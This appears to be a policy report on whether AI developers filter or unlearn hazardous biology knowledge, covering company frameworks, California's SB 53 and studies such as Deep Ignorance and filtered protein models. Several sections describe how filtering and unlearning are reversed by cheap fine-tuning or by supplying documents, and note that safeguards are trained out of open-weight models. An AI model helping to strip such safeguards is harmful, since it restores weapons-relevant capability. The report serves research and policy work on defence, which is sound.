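OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical capabilities, partly addresses the timing problem. It requires safeguards during development for any model that OpenAI forecasts will reach its "Critical" level, and a forecast can come before pretraining, when filtering is still possible. However, a model reaches this level in biology only if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. At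 the lower "High" level, which covers help for novices with known threats, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse only before deployment.

Some developers use language that suggests removal to describe other safeguards. Magic, which develops coding models, writes that its mitigations "aim to disable dangerous capabilities of our models once detected". Unlearning would fit that description, but Magic's two examples are refusal training and output monitoring, which leave the capabilities in place.

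NVIDIA plans to restrict fine-tuning in its NeMo customisation software, "reducing the options to retrain a model on data related to dangerous tasks". This could support data filtering by making the filtered material harder to add back. But the restriction would apply only to people who use NeMo, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can fine-tune it with other software.

xAI's test for deployment may even favour refusal over removal. The company requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model with no knowledge of the subject might still attempt an answer and get it wrong. If xAI counts attempts, that model could fail while one that knows the answers and declines to give them would pass.

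### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind changed

Anthropic has never put much weight on training data in its plans for dangerous models. In October 2024 it published a non-binding outline of its future safeguards, which Anthropic (2026) still keeps on its policy page. The outline has four layers:

- Access controls adjust the safeguards for different groups of users.
- Classifiers check prompts and answers as the model produces them.
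- Slower monitoring uses a cheap model to scan conversations and a stronger one to examine anything suspicious.
- A response team patches newly discovered jailbreaks.

All four operate after training. The May 2025 version of the policy came slightly closer to removal. It said that if the required safeguards were not ready, Anthropic might take interim measures such as "downgrading to a less-capable model in a particular domain", as METR quotes it. Anthropic could have done this by using a model trained without hazardous biology, but also by falling back on an older, weaker model.

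Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version no longer includes that wording. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the first version also committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic now makes narrower commitments to delay that depend on what its competitors are doing. A firm promise to pause might have given the company a reason to filter its training data, because a model that never reached the next level would not have triggered the pause.

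Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve its existing protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It names classifiers "at least as robust" as its first set, access controls for trusted users, red-teaming and security measures, but not filtering or unlearning. This may be partly because it has grown wary of fixed lists. For future levels of capability, it says that "providing a specific list of controls is overly rigid", and it would rather have developers make a strong argument that their models are safe.

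For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to show that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause catastrophe, including with "stolen or modified model weights". Anthropic's main answer is strong security against theft. Data filtering could strengthen a developer's case because it would still offer some protection if that security failed.

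One clause in the current policy could indirectly lead Anthropic to filter training data. Anthropic promises to "make a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard" if it has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. If a competitor showed that a cheap biology filter worked much better than Anthropic's own measures, this clause would put some pressure on the company. Anthropic adds that it would not necessarily delay a model to catch up.

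Google DeepMind changed its framework less. Version 3.1, from April 2026, lists the same example safeguards against misuse as version 3.0, from September 2025. It adds a lower CBRN threshold, for models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm", so the company will start applying safeguards to less capable models. The company also says that it applies mitigations throughout a model's life, including in training, and sometimes before a threshold is reached. These mitigations could include filtering, but the company doesn't promise it. A footnote refers to a separate technical paper, so the company's researchers may well consider more methods than the framework lists.

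The framework's only explicit check on training data is a review "for signs of tampering". It is listed among the security measures and, like the similar check in the EU Code, is meant to detect sabotage.

Google DeepMind also warns that releasing weights may allow "the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". This warning applies less to filtering than to refusal training or classifiers, but the company sets only a general condition for an open release. It may accept a lower level of security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. Google publishes the Gemma family of open-weight models, so the framework would have been a natural place to commit to filtering their data.

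Anthropic and Google have both signed the EU Code of Practice, which gives filtering as its first example of a safety mitigation, but neither company includes filtering in its own list of mitigations. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text that developers can adapt, is based largely on the Code and has also become less specific. The summary of the August 2025 version called for "safety mitigations such as training data filtering", along with staged access and other measures. The summary of the November version calls only for "sufficient safety mitigations". METR doesn't present either version as its recommendation, and the change may only reflect a shorter summary. But a company that borrowed the newer wording would have one less reminder to consider filtering its training data.

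### Why a company with a closed model prefers classifiers

The Frontier Model Forum's joint industry report discusses filtering more openly than most of the individual frameworks. It lists filtering and unlearning among the common types of mitigation and explains that developers can find hazardous documents with keywords or classifiers. It says developers "currently rely more heavily on post-deployment mitigations" because they can implement and assess those more reliably, and it lists unlearning among "exploratory methods".

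The filter in *Deep Ignorance* needed little computation, so computation is probably not the main obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum is more concerned about losing dual-use knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. It writes, "Removing all such content would severely degrade model usefulness".

That argument is strong against removing all dual-use knowledge, which hardly anyone proposes, but much weaker against removing detailed weapons protocols, which few paying customers need. The Frontier Model Forum repeats the familiar objection that a model may infer what a filter removed. This does apply to a narrow filter, which removes little that customers pay for but may leave enough for the model to fill the gap. Broadening the filter makes it harder to get around but removes more of what customers pay for.

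A company that keeps its weights private can largely avoid this choice. It can exempt trusted researchers from a classifier, as Anthropic does. Similarly, the developers of AlphaFold 3 eventually gave mpox researchers access. If a company filtered the training data instead, it would have to train another version of the model for these researchers and maintain both. The Frontier Model Forum raises the same problem with distillation, which trains a specialised model from a more general one. A company could distil a medical model that lacks weapons knowledge, but it would need several distilled models to serve different customers.

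Mistakes are also easier to correct in a classifier than in a data filter. When someone finds a new jailbreak, the company can retrain the classifier on examples of it and update the product. If a data filter misses a set of hazardous papers, the model has already been trained on them by the time anyone notices. The company can add other safeguards, but a corrected filter has no effect until the next pretraining run.

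Classifiers are also easier to test than data filtering. A company can attack its model with the classifier on and off and compare the results, but it usually has no unfiltered version of a filtered model. Being able to make this comparison helps a safety team that has to convince executives or a regulator before a launch that a safeguard works.

Filtering could still be useful to such a company. METR notes that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. For its most advanced threshold, Anthropic also recommends that developers guard against malicious employees, and notes that internal tools may be "less restricted than product surfaces". An employee with access to a version without classifiers could ask about hazardous topics without being blocked by them. Filtering would limit what that employee could learn, without the company having to decide whom to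 trust.

Competition makes it harder for one company to remove hazardous knowledge on its own. Anthropic explains its 2026 rewrite partly by warning that if careful developers paused alone, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". Google DeepMind says that some mitigations have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. This concern applies to filtering, because customers who wanted help with virology could go to a rival, and so could an attacker. The argument is weaker for material that almost no honest customer wants, since removing it should lose a company very little business.

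### What developers report having done

Casper and colleagues carried out the widest check on disclosures, reading the technical reports and model cards of ten popular open-weight models. A model card is a developer's published description of a model and its testing. The researchers began with the organisations with the most model downloads on Hugging Face by 15 October 2025, and took the most downloaded 2025 release from each. They looked for any mention of data curation for safety, ignoring curation meant only to improve quality.

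| What the documents contain on data curation for safety | Models |
|---|---|
| A dedicated section | Granite-3.3 (IBM) |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron-Nano (NVIDIA), Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) |
| No mention | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek), EXAONE-Deep (LG), LLaDA-8B (GSAI-ML), GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) |

Six of the ten therefore mention data curation, making it the most commonly reported of the five kinds of safeguard the researchers looked for. The number that filtered out hazardous knowledge may be lower. Casper and colleagues note that some of the longer passages are about safety fine-tuning later in training, not filtering the pretraining data. They also counted any curation for safety, which could mean removing obscenity or abuse. However, they point out that a developer that reports nothing may still have filtered its data. The audit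 measured how much developers wrote and did not assess how well the filters worked.

The developers that disclose data curation are not always the ones that promise it. NVIDIA and Microsoft each described data curation in a paragraph of a technical report, but the safeguards that METR quotes from their frameworks don't include it. IBM published the fullest account of the ten but is not among METR's twelve companies with a framework. Reading only the frameworks would lead someone to underestimate how common data curation is, and the technical reports could be mistaken for commitments to it.

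The developers say much less about whether their models can withstand modification. None of the ten says it has trained a model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI says it tested its model before release by fine-tuning it for harmful purposes. Amazon, which was not one of the ten, says in its framework that it trains its models to withstand malicious fine-tuning by customers. Some developers, including Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA, have released separate safety classifiers that people can run with their open-weight models. These are useful to a business that wants a safe product, but a malicious user can choose not to run them.

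The results for image and video generators were worse. Casper and colleagues chose models that earlier studies had named as common tools for making deepfakes. Only two of them, FLUX and Wan2.x, came with any mention of data curation for safety, in one to three sentences each. The industry's firmest promises concern child abuse images in the training data for such models, but most of these developers were not among the companies that made those promises.

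OpenAI's gpt-oss has the best-documented testing of the ten. Casper and colleagues report that one implementation of filtering proved ineffective in OpenAI's own study of fine-tuning attacks on the model. They suggest that success may depend on the details of a filter, but they had trouble comparing this one with others because model cards often omit how much data a developer removed and how much computation it spent on filtering. Both figures would fit on one line and would help readers distinguish a serious effort from a short list of banned words.

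Anthropic has published much more about filtering as research than as company practice. The experiments by Chen and colleagues show that the company can filter training data, but neither the experiments nor its current scaling policy commits it to filtering the data for the Claude models it sells.

Developers of biological models have made some of the clearest disclosures. The ESM3 and Evo 2 teams named the viral data they left out, so other researchers could test how much ability was missing. A developer that says only that it removed harmful content gives researchers nothing comparable to test. Biological databases have labels that make such exclusions fairly easy to define. Chatbot developers therefore can't copy the approach exactly, but they could at least name the topics their filters cover.

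Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Its policy requires each report to describe the company's security, deployment and alignment mitigations and discuss how effective they are. Data filtering doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, but the company could include it. Doing so would come close to a promise to keep filtering, because Anthropic says it will either keep to the practices a Risk Report describes or report noteworthy changes. That commitment would be the policy's strongest safeguard against the company dropping a filter without saying so.

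The public may not see all the details, because Anthropic allows itself to redact sensitive information and gives its training methods as an example. It must disclose that it has redacted something and try to explain the redaction briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and in some circumstances outside reviewers do too. Those reviewers could say whether the full account of a filter was convincing, even if they couldn't repeat the redacted parts.

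Casper and colleagues describe a possible alternative to taking a developer's word that it filtered its data. In proof of training, a developer uses cryptography to show that it trained a model in a certain way. It could prove, for instance, that it excluded particular documents, without revealing the rest of its data. The proof requires far too much computation for a model with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of data. Even if it were practical, it would show only that those documents were missing, and someone would still have to decide whether they were the right ones to exclude.

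### California makes developers keep to what they publish

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, as quoted by METR. Because the law requires compliance, a company that broke a promise in its framework would now be violating state law. Previously, it would have faced little more than criticism.

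SB 53 is binding, but it doesn't name filtering, unlearning or any other control on hazardous training data. It requires developers to describe how they set capability thresholds, apply mitigations, use outside assessors and protect unreleased weights. Anthropic, which supported the law, praised it for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". A developer could comply by writing that it relies entirely on refusal training and classifiers, and then using them.

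Like the voluntary frameworks, it also seems to put assessment before mitigation. Developers must describe how they apply mitigations "based on the results of assessments". A developer could assess a planned model by forecasting its capabilities, but the more natural reading is that it tests a trained model and then responds. By then, as under those frameworks, it is too late to filter the model's training data.

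SB 53's effect depends on which document a company treats as its framework. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, and says that its scaling policy "remains our voluntary safety policy". A promise to filter data would therefore probably not be enforceable under SB 53 if it appeared only in the scaling policy and not in the compliance framework. Anthropic says the separation lets the voluntary policy reflect what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

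Making promises enforceable may discourage companies from making specific ones. A company that writes "we filter all pretraining data for weapons protocols" takes on a legal risk if one dataset slips through, while one that writes "we apply appropriate safeguards" takes on very little. Amazon's sentence about data review would be hard to breach even in an SB 53 framework, because it describes only a process that "aims to identify and redact" certain data. Lawyers may well prefer such wording, and the law gives them no reason to ask for anything more exact.

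New York's RAISE Act is another law that builds on the companies' frameworks, according to GovAI. Such laws take much of their content from what developers choose to write, so if developers leave out filtering, making their frameworks enforceable does not add a filtering requirement.

SB 53 could still lead developers to address filtering, because it requires them to describe how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". If developers came to agree that filtering out weapons protocols was best practice, each large company would have to explain how it had taken that into account, even if it did not filter. A final NIST guide that recommended filtering could have a similar effect, but the agency's guide is still a draft. The industry does not seem close to a consensus either, since the Frontier Model Forum still calls the effectiveness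 of filtering and unlearning "an active area of research".

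## Is the evidence strong enough to make removal an expectation?

The evidence is strong enough to expect a developer to filter hazardous biology out of its training data before it publishes a capable language model's weights, but not to treat the filtered model as safe. Filtering has withstood far more retraining than unlearning has, but reversing it costs less than $100 in computing for the models that researchers have tested. Unlearning may help on a hosted model, but it has usually failed within a few hundred steps of retraining when outside researchers have tested it.

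### The best evidence for filtering

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They trained one model on the full dataset and the others on data from which they had filtered out dual-use biology. The models were otherwise alike, so any large difference between them probably came from the filtering.

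O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with the multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues had published alongside their unlearning method. The biology questions cover subjects close to weapons work, such as mutations that help a virus spread, but the answers are fairly harmless. A model can also score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, they hid the options and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and filtering did not appear to harm their general knowledge, common sense or reading.

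The researchers then retrained the models on biology papers of the kind the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, on about 300 million tokens. The study compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, a relative of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes hazardous text. Retraining on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents could therefore remove a post-training safeguard by accident, but would be unlikely to undo filtering that way.

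These models were small and had no chatbot training, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the original biology questions. A larger model may learn more from each document that a filter misses, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models need stricter filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that a more skilful attacker might do better than they did.

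The evidence that filtering spares legitimate biology also has a gap. The researchers tested high-school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics, where a filter would be most likely to hurt honest users, because those subjects overlap so much with the hazardous questions.

### Filtered protein models recovered for less than $80

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions tested filtering on models trained on proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn patterns in the chains much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The team trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives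 from the training data, while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

Filtering made the models worse at filling in missing amino acids in viral proteins. It also made the larger models worse at predicting how mutations change a viral protein and which distant parts of the chain touch when it folds. Performance on other proteins barely changed.

The effect of filtering grew with model size because the filtered models improved less on viral proteins as they got larger than the unfiltered ones did. The researchers scored mutation predictions by how well they correlated with laboratory results, where 1 would be perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

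The filter therefore selectively affected predictions about viruses, but it did not distinguish good uses of virology from bad ones. A vaccine designer needs predictions about viral proteins as much as an attacker does. The averages also hide large differences between virus families. Retroviruses, which include HIV, accounted for most of the loss, while some other families showed almost none.

When the researchers retrained the filtered models on the missing proteins, nearly all of the lost ability came back. The most expensive case, a 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, which would cost $47 to $79. At the same prices, recovery would cost about $15 for the 650-million-parameter model and less than $2 for the 150-million-parameter one. The cost rose faster than model size over that range, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for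 much larger models.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Language models with 6.9 billion parameters | Protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters |
| Material removed | Up to about one document in twelve | Up to 4.8% of protein entries |
| Effect on the target subject | Down to chance on the harder test | Worse on viral proteins, especially in larger models |
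| Effect on other abilities | No apparent loss, but virology untested | Almost none |
| Computing cost of reversal | Under $100, as Maiwald and colleagues estimate | At most about $80 |

Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, all with the same basic design. They tested the models' skill with viral proteins, and nobody yet has a good way to convert such scores into a risk of attack.

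*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a study by Wei, Siegel and Henderson with Scale AI and other partners, suggests that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of a filtered biological model, where common techniques can recover it. Maiwald and colleagues are more optimistic, because their models needed data from a viral family to predict its proteins well. The two teams used different models and tests, so both could be right.

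### How a durable safeguard can be cheap to reverse

In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering is durable only compared with unlearning and similar methods, which cost almost nothing to undo. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the study's full retraining runs took about 10 hours on a single chip, or $50. At that rate, undoing an unlearning method in 300 steps would cost about $1.50, and undoing a safeguard that took 30 times as many steps would cost about $45.

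A common rule of thumb for the computation used in training shows why the total stays so low:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The model is the same size in pretraining and retraining, so the difference in compute comes from the number of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens to train each model and 305 million to attack it, about 1,800 times fewer. A filtered model can already handle language and basic biology, so the attacker has to teach it only one subject.

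By the same rule, the cost of retraining on the same text would rise to about $5,000 for a model 100 times as large. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, argues that the largest open-weight models also take substantial expertise to run and fine-tune, so the risk from them is likely to come mainly from well-resourced attackers.

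None of these figures includes the cost of finding the right data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands, and they expect getting the data to be harder. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and test questions. O'Brien and colleagues infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help.

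That estimate could be too high, since an attacker doesn't have to pay experts to write test questions. It could also be too low, because Li and colleagues deliberately collected fairly harmless material, and dangerous protocols would be harder to get. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a bottleneck data is. Data is hardly a bottleneck for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

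A lack of skill would stop many people, and Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model. But only one person has to know how, because, as Concordia AI and Z.ai warn in their framework, someone who makes a harmful version of a model can distribute it to many others. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already published thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards trained away. Attackers as a group might therefore have to obtain the data, computing and expertise only once.

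### Knowledge can come back through documents and search

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 biology questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the right paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Circuit breaking helped because it disrupted how the models handled the subject itself, so combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack. None of the defences worked when the researchers both retrained the models and gave them the abstracts.

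O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the added danger may be limited, because a person who can find a document with a search tool could simply read it. Bogen and colleagues describe a case where reading isn't enough. A user already has instructions for making a toxic molecule but doesn't understand them, and the model explains the difficult steps. A filter aimed at particular facts may leave that ability to explain largely intact.

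A model that knows nothing about a subject may be worse at searching for information about it, as human novices are. Casper and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has tested this directly in large models. This is one of the more important gaps in the evidence because developers increasingly give their models search tools. If models search badly when they know nothing about a subject, filtering is considerably more useful than the abstract test suggests.

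### Why unlearning is a weak basis for a rule

Barez and colleagues think unlearning is best suited to privacy, where the task is to erase specific data about a person. Safety is harder because the aim is to remove an ability. Planning a chemical synthesis, for example, draws on many facts and skills spread throughout a model, most of them harmless, so a developer may have no clear set of documents to unlearn.

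Unlearning could make a model less safe in some respects. A model that no longer understands software vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations. Repeated unlearning also causes cumulative damage, because each round starts with a model that the last round damaged. A developer required to remove knowledge of every newly discovered hazard might gradually ruin its product.

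Barez and colleagues also cite experiments in which hazardous knowledge returned after a small amount of training on harmless, unrelated text. An attacker able to train such a model wouldn't need dangerous data to recover the knowledge.

Bogen and colleagues, whose team includes lawyers as well as computer scientists, set out five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what it can do:

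- Suppressing an output does not take the training data out of the model.
- Taking data out does not guarantee that the output will disappear.
- A model can produce more than its training data contained, because a user's prompt may supply what is missing.
- Harmless output can still help someone with a harmful project.
- Both removal and suppression can damage knowledge that nobody meant to touch.

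The second mismatch is as much a problem for filtering as for unlearning. Bogen and colleagues illustrate it with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. Those pictures included people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey. High-school chemistry is enough to work out the formulas of some toxic molecules, and hardly anyone would want a model without it.

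Bogen and colleagues advised policymakers to ask for reasonable efforts instead of perfect results, and to stop hoping for a model that can do "everything but X". They also doubted that unlearning would improve much soon.

### New methods from 2026

Two 2026 papers try to explain why unlearning is so easy to reverse, and to fix it. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), existing methods mostly change the dominant patterns in a model's internal activity, which retraining quickly restores. The proposed method targets weaker patterns, which are harder to restore. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to models learning to block the knowledge instead of losing it. Its method restricts how training can change the model, to prevent it from merely blocking the knowledge. Both papers report that their methods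 outperform earlier ones.

Inventors' claims about such defences need outside testing before anyone bases a rule on them. Casper and colleagues observe that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that the defences have done much worse when other researchers attacked them.

Glarou and Jaggi had more success by suppressing knowledge during pretraining, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the main training data and, every 50 steps, used some of the removed documents to suppress the model's medical knowledge. They measured how much retraining a model needed before it could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 100,000 tokens, and one with filtering and suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many.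 Adding Li and colleagues' unlearning method after pretraining raised the number to only about 1.5 times that of filtering alone.

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, which is encouraging, and general performance declined only slightly. But 2 million tokens is only about 15 to 20 books' worth of text. O'Brien and colleagues had tried another active approach, adding false biology to the training data, and it often raised their models' scores on the hazardous questions. Using the removed material during training therefore seems promising, but the results depend heavily on how it is used.

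### Should a law require filtering before open release?

The main argument for a legal requirement is that a developer has to filter before anyone can test the finished model. A rule that applied to every developer would also protect careful ones from losing customers to rivals that don't filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* calls filtering "a safer option" while safeguards added after training remain weak.

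Even so, the researchers with the best results do not call for a mandate. O'Brien and colleagues call filtering "a useful component" of managing the risks of open-weight models. In their framework, Concordia AI and Z.ai rank filtering among the most durable defences but do not consider it a complete one.

Legitimate biologists would bear much of the burden of a mandate. Hospitals and laboratories can run open-weight models on their own computers when their data is too sensitive to send elsewhere, but a virologist there would get the same filtered model as everyone else. This objection is less serious because reversing a filter takes few resources. A laboratory with its own data and a competent programmer could restore what it needed, though a student or a small clinic probably could not.

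A legislator would also have to decide how much to remove. Casper and colleagues agree with the *International AI Safety Report* that filtering works best on broad fields, so a mandate limited to weapons protocols might achieve little.

The protein study gives some hope for narrow filters. For the 650-million-parameter model, removing 0.11% of the entries had more than half the effect of removing 4.8%. But protein databases label each entry by species, whereas hazardous paragraphs on the internet have no such labels.

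A developer could also obey the law with a poor filter. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's experimental filter cut a model's above-chance score on harmful questions by a third. A rule that required "filtering" without setting a standard would treat this result and the near-total ignorance reported in *Deep Ignorance* as equally good. It would also give developers no credit for going further, as Glarou and Jaggi did.

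The evidence better supports a softer rule. A developer planning to publish a highly capable model could be required to state, before pretraining, what hazardous material it would filter out, or explain why it would not filter. The law would not have to adopt a single definition of hazardous biology, and an official could challenge a weak explanation while the developer still had time to change the data.

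### Should the law set a robustness standard instead?

A government could require a model to withstand attack and let the developer choose the method, as the EU Code of Practice does in general terms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a stricter version, in which an advanced model could be released openly only with "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". Such a standard would reward better methods as they appeared. It would also expose weak unlearning, which would satisfy a rule that only required developers to use unlearning.

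The evidence is hard to assess because there is no agreed test of how well safeguards resist attack. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers measure resistance in steps, tokens, computation or effort, and that a small change in the settings can change the result. A safeguard may withstand one kind of attack and fail against another. Without common tests, developers have an incentive to build superficial safeguards that pass whichever test they choose.

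Filtering withstood about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* but only 100,000 in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, a 3,000-fold difference. The teams used different subjects, filters and model sizes. They also used different tests of whether filtering had failed, and matching another model's predictions of medical prose is probably much easier than learning to answer difficult questions. A law that required resistance to "one million tokens of fine-tuning" would therefore mean almost nothing unless it also specified the test.

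Regulators would then have to choose a pass mark, which the EU Code leaves open. If the mark were low, meeting it would show little about whether a model could withstand a serious attacker. A high mark would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models. Some people would welcome that ban, but a legislature should decide on it openly rather than leave it to test designers.

A workable standard would probably need outside testers, who would retrain the model, give it relevant documents, and count the cost of data and labour as well as computing. These tests would require a finished model, so the standard would work best alongside a duty to consider filtering before training.

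### Would access controls work better?

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering protein models isn't enough alone, and that access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them may also have to be controlled. Approved scientists could keep using the full model. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could instead offer everyone a filtered model and give trusted users access to a database of the missing material. This would make use of a filtered model's ability to draw on hazardous documents it is given, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering.

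*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) develops the technique of keeping dual-use knowledge in removable parts of a model. With this technique, a company might not have to train separate versions for approved users and the public.

However, access controls work only if every developer of a comparable model adopts them, while a filter gives some protection even if only one developer uses it. Restricting access to weights also removes much of the value of open models. Outside researchers use these models to check developers' claims and study how models work, and other users adapt them to languages that large companies neglect.

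Some experimental evidence supports controlling biological data, since the protein models depended on examples from each viral family. But such control is only a partial barrier, because Maiwald and colleagues found that further training on non-viral data, which the filter had allowed, restored some of the lost ability to predict viral mutations.

Specialised biological models are the hardest case for all three policies. They are small and take little compute to retrain, and the data most useful to them is often the most dangerous. They also have the fewest protections at present. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards of some kind in 95% of frontier language models but in only 1.4% of other notable biological models. A filtering rule written for chatbots would miss most of these models.
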